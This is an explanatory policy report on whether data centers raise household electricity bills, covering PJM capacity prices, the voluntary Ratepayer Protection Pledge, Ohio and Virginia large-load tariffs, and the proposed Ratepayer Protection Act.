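*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article from the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew most, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, reports that the relationship also held in a regression, which separates the effect of growing demand from other influences on price. Demand growth was one of the most stable factors in the results.

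The likely reason is that higher electricity sales spread the grid's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. Data center developers can fairly cite this finding as evidence that growth in demand need not raise prices. But it may not apply to household bills in 2026, for several reasons.

The most important limitation is the period the study covers. Its data end before June 2025, when customers in PJM started paying the $270 capacity price, so they include none of the $29.4 billion. They also end before most of the AI build-out. The forecast PJM made in 2024 included 7,927 megawatts of data-center demand, and the one it made in 2026 included 21,470, although for a later year.

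The study also covers demand growth from all sources. A state whose demand grew because of new houses and shops could spread its costs with far less risk than one that relied on a few data centers.

A study of average retail prices can also show a benefit from growth that households never receive. Suppose households in a state pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, businesses pay 10 cents, and each group buys half the power, so the average price is 13 cents. If a data center then increases total sales by a fifth and pays 8 cents, the average falls to about 12.2 cents, although no household pays any less. Even if the data center pushed household prices up by a cent, the average would still be lower than before.

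Finally, the direction of causation is uncertain. Large customers look for cheap power, so some states may have attracted growth because their prices were already low or falling. A regression can reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Why both findings can be right

PJM's records suggest that growth could lower prices when the grid has capacity to spare and raise them when capacity is short. For the year beginning in June 2020, PJM wanted a reserve of 15.5% and ended up with 23.3%. With that much to spare, a new customer mostly helps pay for existing plants and lines. For the year beginning in June 2028, PJM wants 20% and has 14.7%, so a new customer competes with everyone else for scarce capacity and raises the price for all of them.

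On this reading, the national study describes what happens while a region has spare capacity, and the monitor describes what happens once that capacity runs out. Regions will reach that point at different times. Where utilities own their power plants and there is no capacity auction, a shortage would probably raise prices more slowly, as the cost of new plants was added to regulated rates.

The Berkeley result suggests that a region with spare capacity could meet the Framework's request that households pay no more as a result of new data centers, provided that regulators pass the savings on to households and not only to large customers. It cannot show that any particular household is protected.

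Households in PJM can no longer avoid an increase entirely. Even if the monitor's estimate were four times too high, a typical household would still be paying more than $2 a month because of data centers, and the Framework allows no increase. The auctions have fixed the capacity price through May 2029, and the monitor calls the effect of the first three auctions "irreversible", Utility Dive (2026) reported. Some of the data centers behind these charges were already running, so the Framework's reference to "new" data centers may not cover them. But most of the cost in the December 2025 auction came from sites still to be built, which the White House says should not raise household bills.

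### The next few years

Capacity charges for PJM's households should level off for a while. The capacity price is $329 for the current year and will be $333 next year and $325 the year after, and the price cap covers one more auction after that. Any large increase in bills before June 2030 would therefore have to come mainly from energy, transmission or local wires.

After that, the outlook is much less certain. The American Public Power Association notes that the cap applies to only four auctions, and the fourth is planned for December. Without the cap, the latest price would have been about $555, so capacity charges could rise by around 70% if the cap expired while the region was as short of power as it is now.

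Whether PJM will still be short of capacity depends mostly on data centers. PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030 and 222 by 2036, according to a New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). PJM has said data-center demand alone could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). S&P Global (2026) projects a shortfall of 15 gigawatts by 2030, more than twice the current one.

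These projections could easily be too high, because most of the requests utilities have received may never lead to a working data center. But the uncertainty itself also raises costs. The New Jersey report finds that investors are reluctant to build power plants partly because they cannot tell how much of the forecast demand will arrive. If they wait and the data centers do get built, the shortage will last longer.

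## What did technology companies promise in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge?

Seven technology companies promised to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their new data centers need, even if they don't use the electricity. The promise is voluntary, and nobody is assigned to check it. Most of the companies already had similar policies, and they can keep the promise only where utilities and regulators agree to the terms.

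Trump announced the Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. He told Congress that technology companies had "the obligation to provide for their own power needs" and could build power plants alongside their data centers, according to WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March.

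That day, Trump (2026) declared in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* that the companies "guarantee" that data centers will not increase household electricity costs. In the Pledge itself, the companies agree to "protect American consumers from price hikes" through five kinds of action, but they do not guarantee the result. Trump also proclaimed the Pledge to be national policy but did not tell any agency to enforce it.

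### The five commitments

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies will first "build, bring, or buy" enough power to meet their new demand, and pay its full cost. They may own the plant or buy from someone else's, as long as it is "new or otherwise additive". This condition matters where capacity is short, because a company that bought an existing plant's output would leave less for everyone else.

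The pledge does not define "additive". The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that nuclear restarts and existing contracts with plants under construction might both qualify. A restart adds supply, but a contract with an unfinished plant may add none if the owner would have finished the plant anyway.

The pledge also leaves unclear how much power a company has to add, and when. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that the builder of a three-gigawatt data center should add at least three gigawatts to the grid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge to have data centers pay* (2026). The text contains no such ratio, and a ratio would need more detail anyway, since three gigawatts of solar panels produce nothing at night. The text doesn't require the new plant to open before the data center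 does, so a company could keep its word and still raise its neighbors' bills for several years while it waited for the plant.

Anthropic, an AI developer that did not sign the Pledge, had promised in its own policy on 11 February to cover price increases caused by its demand where new supply was not yet running, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. None of the Pledge's five commitments includes such a promise.

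In the Pledge, the companies commit to paying only for their "new energy demands". The broadest wording, about paying for "all of the energy" that data centers need "no matter what", appears in a sentence about what Trump is asking for. In July, however, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that signatories were committing to the broader version (EPA, 2026).

The second commitment is to pay for all new power lines and other delivery equipment "required to service their data centers". This includes "adequate network upgrade costs", meaning improvements to the shared grid beyond the site. That is more than many data centers have paid. But "adequate" could let a company pay only part of the cost, and "required" doesn't settle the old question of which equipment the utility would have built anyway.

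Third, companies will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power. This should reduce the risk that households pay for equipment built for a data center that never opens. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, interviewed in the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid’s hardest problems* (2026), thinks this commitment may be the most achievable part of the Pledge because several states already require such contracts, often for 10 to 15 years. The Pledge sets no minimum contract length or payment. Even with a 15-year contract, other customers could have to pay for a power line for the rest of its life after the contract ends, unless the utility finds a new user for it.

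The fourth commitment, to hire and train local workers, has no direct effect on bills. In the fifth, companies agree to work with grid operators and make their backup generators available during shortages "whenever possible". The White House left that qualification out of its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

### Who checks, and who pays for a leased building?

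The Pledge has no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. Power Magazine also found no provision for independent audits and no method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. Without such a method, even a company acting in good faith would struggle to prove it had complied.

Perkins Coie expects enforcement to be mainly reputational and political. Kratsios described it similarly at the signing, saying the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*). Trump said developers would get federal approvals for their power projects in two to four weeks, the Washington Examiner reported. He could in principle have withheld these fast approvals from companies that broke the pledge, but its text does not make them depend on compliance.

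The pledge also leaves unclear whether a leased data center counts as the tenant's. The companies' promises cover "their data centers", but AI companies often run their models in buildings that someone else owns. Anthropic has acknowledged the same problem with its own policy and said it was still working out how to measure and address the effect of its leased capacity on electricity bills.

The White House later signed up many of the data-center landlords, including Equinix, Digital Realty and Crusoe. This helps, but the pledge has no rule for which of two signatories should pay, and some developers are not listed. Related Digital, for example, is working with Oracle on a Michigan site for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page lists Oracle and OpenAI as signatories, but not Related Digital.

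### The July expansion

On 23 July Trump announced that 23 governors had signed the pledge, along with at least 187 companies, among them 27 developers of data centers and 55 utilities (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). According to the White House's undated web page, more than 300 organizations have signed, and Anthropic is not among them.

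All 23 governors who joined the pledge are Republicans. The Republican governors of Florida, New Hampshire and Vermont were the only three who declined, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026).

In an addendum to the July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the governors agreed to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", though their power to do so may be limited. AARP, which represents older Americans, told its members in South Carolina that their governor's signature did not automatically change state law or their bills.

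The White House argues on its web page that the expansion answers doubts about enforcement, because the regulators, buyers and sellers who determine power prices have now all made commitments. But the signatories include no state utility commission or regional grid operator. The governors of Georgia and Louisiana both signed, but voters elect the utility commissioners in those states, so the governors cannot simply tell them what to decide.

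The White House also says the Pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and protects 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby". The 80% seems to be the share of power that participating utilities deliver, and it doesn't measure how much data centers pay. A data center can also raise a household's bill without being nearby.

Some utilities said signing would not require them to change their practices. Indiana Michigan Power was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking", according to statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026).

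### Why a company cannot keep the promise alone

Data centers are utility customers and do not set their own rates. The utility writes the contract or tariff and files it with the state commission, and Peskoe thinks none of the Pledge's commitments will take effect until regulators approve them. The day after the signing, NARUC (2026), the association of state commissions, thanked Trump for his efforts and noted that states are responsible for designing rates to prevent cost shifts.

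The utility may also be reluctant because, as Peskoe explains, it often loses its return on a line if a customer pays for the line directly. The lost profit is large on a billion-dollar project.

State law can make it even harder for a company to bring its own power. Where a utility has a monopoly, a data center generally has to buy power through it rather than from an independent supplier. The R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection* calls this the main obstacle to the first commitment. R Street, a free-market think tank, prefers to let businesses choose their supplier. The paper adds that even with a separate data-center rate, a failed deal could raise the borrowing costs of the utility's parent company, which could in turn raise everyone's rates.

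Even a willing company may also be unable to pay its full share of the cost of regional power lines or of higher capacity prices. Grid operators charge for the lines through utilities, and everyone in a PJM zone pays the same capacity price, so PJM cannot bill a data center for the increase it causes in other people's charges. The company can still help by adding supply.

### Would companies keep it anyway?

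The best argument from the pledge's defenders is that the companies want power quickly and can afford it. Trump said in July that the companies "really don't have a choice" because the electricity they need does not yet exist, according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). In March, Google was about to complete its $4.75 billion purchase of the developer Intersect Power, which would let Google build data centers beside new power plants.

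Companies also need communities to accept them. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). The $50 million a year for the grid upgrade in the earlier example is small by comparison, but paying it may not win over opponents. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which only 15% of data-center opponents mentioned energy costs, while half mentioned the effect on resources.

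Some signatories are less able to pay than others. Power Magazine cites Bloomberg reports from the week of the signing that Oracle planned thousands of job cuts because of pressure on its cash, and that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their site in Abilene, Texas. A promise to pay for unused power matters most when a company scales back its plans, but that is also when the company has the most reason to avoid paying, so a utility would want a binding contract and a deposit.

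In *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026), the climate group Evergreen Action dismissed the Pledge as having "no teeth and no consequences". The industry's response to binding rules is more telling. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a Californian consumer group, told Boak and Daly that signatories were opposing a state bill that would force them to keep their promises. In Congress, the Data Center Coalition supported an early version of the Ratepayer Protection Act but objected after a House committee narrowed it to data centers alone.

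Klaus and MacCarthy are more hopeful and think the Pledge makes it politically safer for states to write rules that protect households, though they found that states had enacted only parts of the Pledge by July. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors. Perkins Coie expects the Pledge to serve as a benchmark when regulators divide costs, even for companies that did not sign. This is probably its main practical value, because a company that has publicly promised to pay for all its upgrades will find it awkward to ask a commission for a discount.

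### What the companies have done

Most of the specific policies came before the Pledge. In early 2025, Google began using its Capacity Commitment Framework, which combines long contracts, minimum payments and collateral. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to seek rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centers. It had already contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new supply in the grid region that includes much of the Midwest. OpenAI promised on 20 January that its Stargate sites would not raise local electricity prices. Amazon had negotiated long-term agreements with minimum charges in several states.

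xAI made the clearest new commitment. At the signing, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputer on the Tennessee–Mississippi border, and would do the same for every additional data center. Unlike the Pledge, her statement specified an amount of power, but it gave no date.

In July the White House listed contracts in several states as proof that the Pledge was "already delivering real relief" (White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026)). Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* reports that the deals between utilities and technology companies that the White House took credit for all predated the Pledge. Georgia Power's rate freeze, also on the list, dates from July 2025.

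Some of these deals also fit the commitments poorly. One is Oracle's agreement with DTE Energy in Michigan. Power Magazine describes the Stargate site there as drawing on DTE's existing resources, supplemented by batteries that the project pays for. Batteries can help at peak times, but they don't generate electricity, so this arrangement doesn't seem to count as building, bringing or buying new power. DTE also promised not to seek another rate increase until at least 2028, but only if Google and Oracle both get their data centers running. It had already requested a $500 million increase in 2026.

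In Louisiana, Meta is to pay the full cost of connecting its Richland Parish data center. Meta's president said in March that other customers would save $650 million over 15 years, while the utility Entergy estimates nearly $3 billion over 20 years. The two figures may cover different agreements. Entergy also wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. Latitude Media reported that a consultant to the state commission concluded the plant would mainly serve Meta and would raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta say the plant is for general growth in demand. If the consultant is right, other customers' bills would rise even if Meta paid all of its connection costs.

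## How do states make data centers pay their own costs?

State utility commissions mainly use large-load tariffs, which are special prices and contract terms for customers with very high demand. Unlike a technology company's promise to pay for the lines it needs, a tariff makes certain payments mandatory. A good tariff protects households reasonably well if a data center never opens, leaves early, or uses much less power than it reserved, but it does little about the regional capacity price.

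### What each term does

A tariff applies only to data centers above a size threshold. A developer could try to stay below it by splitting a campus into smaller accounts, so AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, adds together new buildings under common ownership. Data centers that are actually below the threshold are exempt, even if a region has many of them.

Some commissions also put very large customers in a separate rate class. If data centers share a class with factories, the factories may pay some of the data centers' costs. A separate class makes those costs easier to see, but whether data centers pay them depends on the commission's formula for dividing costs among classes.

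The minimum payment deals with unused capacity. A utility builds for the demand a customer reserves, and the customer pays for a set share of that demand, such as 85%, every month whether it uses the power or not. The minimum can't correct a price that was set too low, because it is calculated from that price.

The payments last only as long as the contract, typically 12 to 14 years at most, while the lines may last 40 or more. An exit fee protects other customers if the data center leaves before the contract ends. Collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, gives the utility something to collect if the company goes bankrupt. Neither covers costs that remain after the contract's scheduled end date.

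### The terms in Ohio and Virginia

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved AEP Ohio's data-center tariff on 9 July 2025. Walmart (2025), which had supported the tariff, later filed the order with Florida's regulators. In November, the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created a similar rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers. The table compares the main terms, using the *Final Order* for Virginia and AEP Ohio's own summary, *Data Center Tariff*, for Ohio.

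| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 megawatts | Any customer of 25 megawatts or more whose average use is at least 75% of its peak |
| Start date | 23 July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Contract | Ramp-up of up to 4 years, then 8 more | 14 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for power lines, 60% for generation |
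| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, unless the company has strong credit and ample cash | $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70% for good credit |
| Leaving early | From five years after the ramp-up, for a further three years of minimum charges | Minimum charges for the rest of the contract |
| Giving up capacity | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it | Up to 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it |

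Ohio's tariff has no minimum for generation because customers there can choose who supplies their power. In Virginia, Dominion owns power plants and has to plan for its customers' needs years ahead. Virginia's commission applies the generation minimum even to most new customers that buy power from a competitor, because Dominion must be ready to serve them if they come back.

Under a separate agreement with AEP Ohio, a developer that cancels a project before it opens, or delays it by more than a year, must repay the full cost of what the utility built for the project. The tariff also excludes data centers from programs that base a customer's transmission charge on its demand in one or six peak hours. This prevents them from avoiding most of the charge by briefly cutting their use, as cryptocurrency miners have done in Texas.

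Both states apply looser rules to earlier customers. Ohio exempts data centers that signed contracts before the tariff took effect. In central Ohio, those contracts covered about 4,000 megawatts of new demand by 2030. AEP Ohio says this exemption could change in its current rate case. In Virginia, developers can avoid the contract and collateral terms by signing before January 2027. The minimum payments also apply to existing customers, except those Dominion was already serving before 2016.

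### What a half-used data center would owe

Suppose a data center in Ohio reserves 200 megawatts but, after its ramp-up, never uses more than 100. AEP Ohio calculates two minimums and charges for the greater. The first is 85% of the customer's highest recent demand, or 85 megawatts. The second counts the first 75 megawatts of reserved capacity as 57.5 and the remaining 125 in full, which totals 182.5, but it is capped at 85% of the reservation, or 170. The data center therefore pays for 170 megawatts, 70 more than its peak use.

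If the charges were $10 per kilowatt a month (an invented figure), the data center would pay $1.7 million a month, while a customer that paid only for what it used would pay $1 million. If the data center left at the earliest opportunity, five years after the ramp-up, it would owe another 36 months of minimum charges, or $61.2 million, the same amount it would have paid by staying for the last three years of its contract.

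In Virginia the same customer would pay for at least 170 megawatts of power lines and 120 megawatts of generation. With three years' notice, it could give up 40 megawatts without a fee, which would reduce those minimums to 136 and 96 megawatts. It would also have to put up $300 million in collateral, or $90 million if it had the best credit.

Whether such payments cover the cost of the lines depends on how much the utility has to build. The Data Center Coalition's expert told PUCO that 6,407 megawatts of data centers, paying a 60% minimum for eight years, would bring in about $2.1 billion in today's money. A new extra-high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years. AEP Ohio replied that it might need three lines. Three lines at that price would cost $3.6 billion, but even an 85% minimum would raise only about $3 billion under the expert's other assumptions. To avoid paying the difference,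 other customers would need the data centers to stay after their contracts ended.

### Does a separate class pay its share?

Virginia's order contains unusually direct evidence on this, because Dominion calculated the return it earned in 2024 on the equipment that serves each class. The customers that will make up GS-5 provided a return of 6.28%, lower than any other class except outdoor lighting, while the large customers that will remain in their old class provided 20.75%. The gap was wider for transmission alone, 3.01% compared with 22.41%.

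So the largest customers, mostly data centers, contributed less to Dominion's profit than households did, relative to the cost of serving each group. This appears to conflict with the finding by Beer and colleagues that there was no quantitative evidence of past subsidies. But the percentages depend on how Dominion divides the cost of shared equipment, and the commission thinks that method no longer suits a system whose growth comes from data centers. It told Dominion to propose alternatives for its next rate review, in 2027.

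Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the delay. The advocacy group has a point, because the new class will begin with strong contracts but still use an old formula. The same order raised a typical household's bill by $11.24 a month in 2026 and will add $2.36 in 2027. Many members of the public told the commission they thought the increase subsidized data centers. The commission answered that Dominion also faced higher labor and material costs.

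### The objection that data centers are singled out

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition wanted PUCO to adopt a different settlement. It would have covered new customers above 50 megawatts in any industry, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that the grid lacked capacity. They argued that a data center and a factory of the same size receive the same service, and that Ohio law bars a utility from treating them differently without "actual and measurable differences". AEP's utilities in Indiana and West Virginia had already agreed to terms for all large customers, so a neutral tariff was possible.

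A manufacturers' group sided with the data centers, even though a tariff for data centers alone would spare its members the tougher terms. It thought those terms should apply only to customers that made new lines necessary.

PUCO replied that the law allows different treatment if there is a reasonable basis. Data centers accounted for about 4,000 of the 4,400 megawatts of new demand under contract in central Ohio. They can run at nearly full power all day, and they share risks that a mixed group of factories does not. An efficiency breakthrough, for example, could reduce demand at all of them at once. PUCO also noted that the tariff does not change prices, so a data center that forecasts its needs accurately pays the same as any other large customer.

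The argument about shared risk is a good one, but a single 200-megawatt factory that closed would leave the same unused line as a data center, and Ohio's tariff offers no protection against that. Virginia largely avoids the problem by defining its customer class by size and steady use, which could include a factory that runs day and night.

Opponents in Ohio are still fighting the tariff. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that it treats AEP Ohio's most promising customers as liabilities. The think tank wants the state's Supreme Court to overturn the tariff, and it wants utilities to design rates that attract large customers with flexible demand. The dispute was headed to that court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

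### What happened to Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because it feared the grid could not serve them reliably. By the time it proposed the tariff in May 2024, developers had asked for more than 30,000 megawatts, over three times the 2023 peak demand of all its customers. PUCO found the pause reasonable but ordered the utility to end it once the tariff took effect.

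Most of the queue then dropped out. Developers requested formal studies for about 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites and had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts by February 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out "speculative or uncertain" projects.

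This is probably right about the first drop, because a study costs at most $100,000, which is trivial for a project of this size, and the developer only has to own, lease or have an option on the site. Developers put off by those requirements were unlikely to build. The second drop, from 13,023 to 5,642, is harder to interpret, because those developers had paid for a study and then declined a binding contract. Some may have been speculating, but others may have found the terms too expensive or the wait too long. AEP (2025) told PJM in September that it expected the new demand to start building up only in 2031.

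Manufacturers doubt that the tariff saves customers money. Their expert testified that it could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also notes that AEP credited contractual minimums with raising its revenue. Guaranteed payments could give a utility less reason to limit construction, though PUCO expects less construction because developers that must pay for the capacity they reserve should ask for less.

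### How many states have such tariffs?

At least eight states have approved special terms for data centers or other very large users. Utility Dive reported that commissions in Ohio, Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have done so for AEP's utilities. Virginia has also approved such terms, and Ohio's utility commission cited earlier tariffs in Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming, designed mainly for cryptocurrency miners. The total is probably a good deal higher, since this count relies heavily on one utility group. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make every state consider such terms.

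The queue of large customers waiting to connect to the grid can grow even under stricter conditions. At AEP's Texas utility, customers that had signed letters of agreement and complied with a state law on connecting large users accounted for 36 gigawatts of demand, up from 13 the previous fall.

### The price a state tariff cannot control

A tariff can make a data center pay for its own capacity, but it doesn't offset the increase in other customers' bills when the capacity price rises. Virginia's tariff offers even less protection from capacity costs because the commission left PJM's capacity charges out of the minimum payment for generation. A data center that uses half the power it reserved therefore owes no minimum payment toward those charges.

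AEP Ohio customers who don't choose a supplier get power that the utility buys for them at auction, and a large data center that suddenly joined them could raise the price they pay. *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* (Ford, 2026) reports that the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered new protections in August 2026. PUCO announced that a data center must now give 180 days' notice, and that AEP Ohio will buy its power separately and charge it the whole cost. This keeps the data center's purchases out of the other customers' auction, but both groups still buy from the same regional market.

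PUCO declined to act on the cost of regional power lines because wholesale transmission charges are outside its authority. Two suppliers to other Ohio utilities had asked it to ensure that data centers' minimum payments and exit fees would reduce the wholesale transmission charges that their customers share.

A tariff could lower the capacity price indirectly by making forecasts more realistic. But in September 2025 AEP multiplied the 13 gigawatts of study requests by the tariff's 85% minimum and gave PJM a figure of 11.1 gigawatts. This was a questionable use of the minimum, which sets what a customer must pay for and is a poor guide to how much power it will use. By February, developers had signed contracts for about half of the 11.1 gigawatts. Manufacturers complained that AEP Ohio's forecast was at least 3.3 gigawatts too high and would drive up capacity payments, according to Energy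 Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.

Forecasts also affect how a state divides costs among its own customers. In July 2026, AEP Ohio cut some disputed forecasts in its rate case by up to 33% after PUCO's staff found that several were significantly overstated, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026).

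Data centers can also compensate households directly, but the sums so far are small. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reported that five companies gave $8.4 million for bill relief through AEP Ohio, enough to give about 21,000 people roughly $400 each.

### Bans, zoning and taxes

A town can refuse a data center altogether, and the Framework asks Congress to leave that power in place. The village council of Lordstown, Ohio, banned new data centers a few days after a developer submitted a plan for one. The state's Supreme Court unanimously refused to make the village consider the plan, according to Law360's *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*.

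Residents of Ashville, another Ohio village, petitioned for a public vote on a data center. In August 2026 the same court ordered the village to send their petitions to elections officials, but the order did not guarantee a vote (Kasler, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers*).

A local ban keeps away the noise and the new substation, but residents can still pay more for capacity if the developer builds elsewhere in PJM.

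Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, and a legislature can repeal the exemption to collect more from the industry. But the added revenue would go to the state budget, so it would lower household electricity bills only if the legislature spent it on that.

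## What would the Ratepayer Protection Act do, and why did the Senate block it?

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) would require state utility commissions to decide, after a public hearing, whether large data centers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. A commission could still decide that they shouldn't, which Senate Democrats gave as their main reason for blocking the bill on 30 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections.

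### The proposed standard

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June. The bill would amend the *Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978* (PURPA) by adding a standard to Section 111(d), which lists federal standards for electric utilities on subjects such as time-of-day prices and the connection of customers' own generators.

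Under the new standard, a utility's rate for a large customer should recover "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve that customer, even if the customer ends its contract or stops buying power. The utility should also obtain financial assurances or contributions to cover the cost before it builds anything. PURPA's definition of "rate" includes contracts, so the standard would apply to privately negotiated deals as well as published tariffs.

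Since PURPA was enacted in 1978, its first standard has been that the rates for each class of customer should reflect the cost of serving that class "to the maximum extent practicable". The new standard is similar but would be stricter, because it drops that qualification and applies to the individual customer. The old standard has been in the law for 48 years, yet Virginia's commission still has not settled whether Dominion's largest customers pay their share.

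The bill has no method for determining which upgrades are "necessary" or what the utility would have built anyway. It also covers only the cost of upgrades, so it would not offset the effect of data centers on PJM's capacity price. The standard would cover more where utilities own their power plants, since a "generation upgrade" could be an entire new plant.

### What "consider" means

The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* requires a state commission to give public notice, hold a hearing, and issue a written decision based on the evidence. The commission must decide whether the standard is "appropriate" for PURPA's purposes, which are to encourage energy conservation, efficient use of utilities' equipment, and equitable rates. It may find the standard inappropriate, or find it appropriate and still decline to adopt it if it publishes its reasons. City-owned utilities and cooperatives that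 set their own prices would go through the same process themselves.

The bill would give a commission one year to begin considering the new standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. A commission that missed its deadline for the standards Congress added in 2021 had to consider them in its next rate case, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 16, §2622*. The bill would extend that rule to the new standard and would not fine commissions for being late.

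The work involved is modest. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) assessed a different bill that would make states consider a standard on reliable power plants. It expected no effect on the federal budget and found that the cost to states would not exceed the legal threshold for costly mandates.

PURPA covers only utilities that sell more than 500 million kilowatt-hours a year to retail customers, roughly what 48,000 households use. A 100-megawatt data center running constantly would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a small rural cooperative could exceed that threshold by serving just one. But PURPA would apply to the cooperative only from the second calendar year after the year its sales passed the threshold, and by then it would probably have built the power lines to serve the data center.

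The bill also exempts a utility from the deadlines if its state has already adopted a comparable standard, the state's commission has held a proceeding on one, or the legislature has voted on one. The outcome of the proceeding or vote doesn't matter, so a vote rejecting the standard would qualify. There is also no limit on how long ago the state acted, whereas for some earlier standards only votes and proceedings from the previous three years counted. The exemption removes the deadlines but not the duty to consider the standard, though that duty has little force without a deadline.

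The exemption applies to each utility separately, so the order that created AEP Ohio's data-center tariff would probably exempt AEP Ohio but not necessarily the state's other utilities. Since at least eight states have already approved special terms for very large customers, the bill would most affect states and utilities that haven't yet faced the problem.

### A 300-megawatt campus and a 90-megawatt campus

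Suppose the bill becomes law and a state adopts the standard word for word. A company then signs a contract for a 300-megawatt campus that needs the $500 million upgrade described earlier, which costs customers $50 million a year. The utility would have to set the company's rate to recover all $50 million. If the company left after five years, it would still owe the rest of the cost.

Before construction began, the company would also have to provide assurances or contributions "to cover the cost", which seems to mean the full $500 million. Virginia's tariff would require $450 million in collateral from a campus of this size, or $135 million if the company had the best credit. The federal wording has no discount for good credit, though a commission might accept a parent company's guarantee.

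The company could still dispute what counts as "incremental", because it would owe less if the utility was going to spend part of the money anyway.

A 90-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as about 75,000 households, but it falls below the bill's 100-megawatt threshold, so the standard would not apply no matter how much its upgrade cost. Two 90-megawatt buildings on one campus would count together if the same customer contracted for both, but it is less clear whether they would if two companies signed separate contracts. A state could choose a lower threshold, as Ohio and Virginia did in setting theirs at 25 megawatts.

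If the state declined to adopt the standard, the bill would change nothing for either campus. Even a willing state might act too late, because it would have two years to decide and a developer can often build a data center in less time.

### From large customers to data centers alone

The data-center industry initially supported the bill. A House subcommittee approved it by voice vote on 24 June, when it still covered any non-residential customer of 100 megawatts or more. "We are committed to paying the full cost of the energy we use," said Josh Levi, the head of the Data Center Coalition, according to Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026).

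The Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represents large factories, told the committee that the definition could raise costs for globally competing companies that had not caused the recent growth in demand. It wanted the bill to cover only "large computational load".

Committee leaders largely agreed. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) keeps the 100-megawatt threshold but also requires that the customer's facilities need electricity "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure" and related systems for data storage and computing. The July text no longer covers a 300-megawatt steel mill, as the June text did, but it would probably still cover a cryptocurrency mine. Both versions have the same cost standard, deadlines and exemptions.

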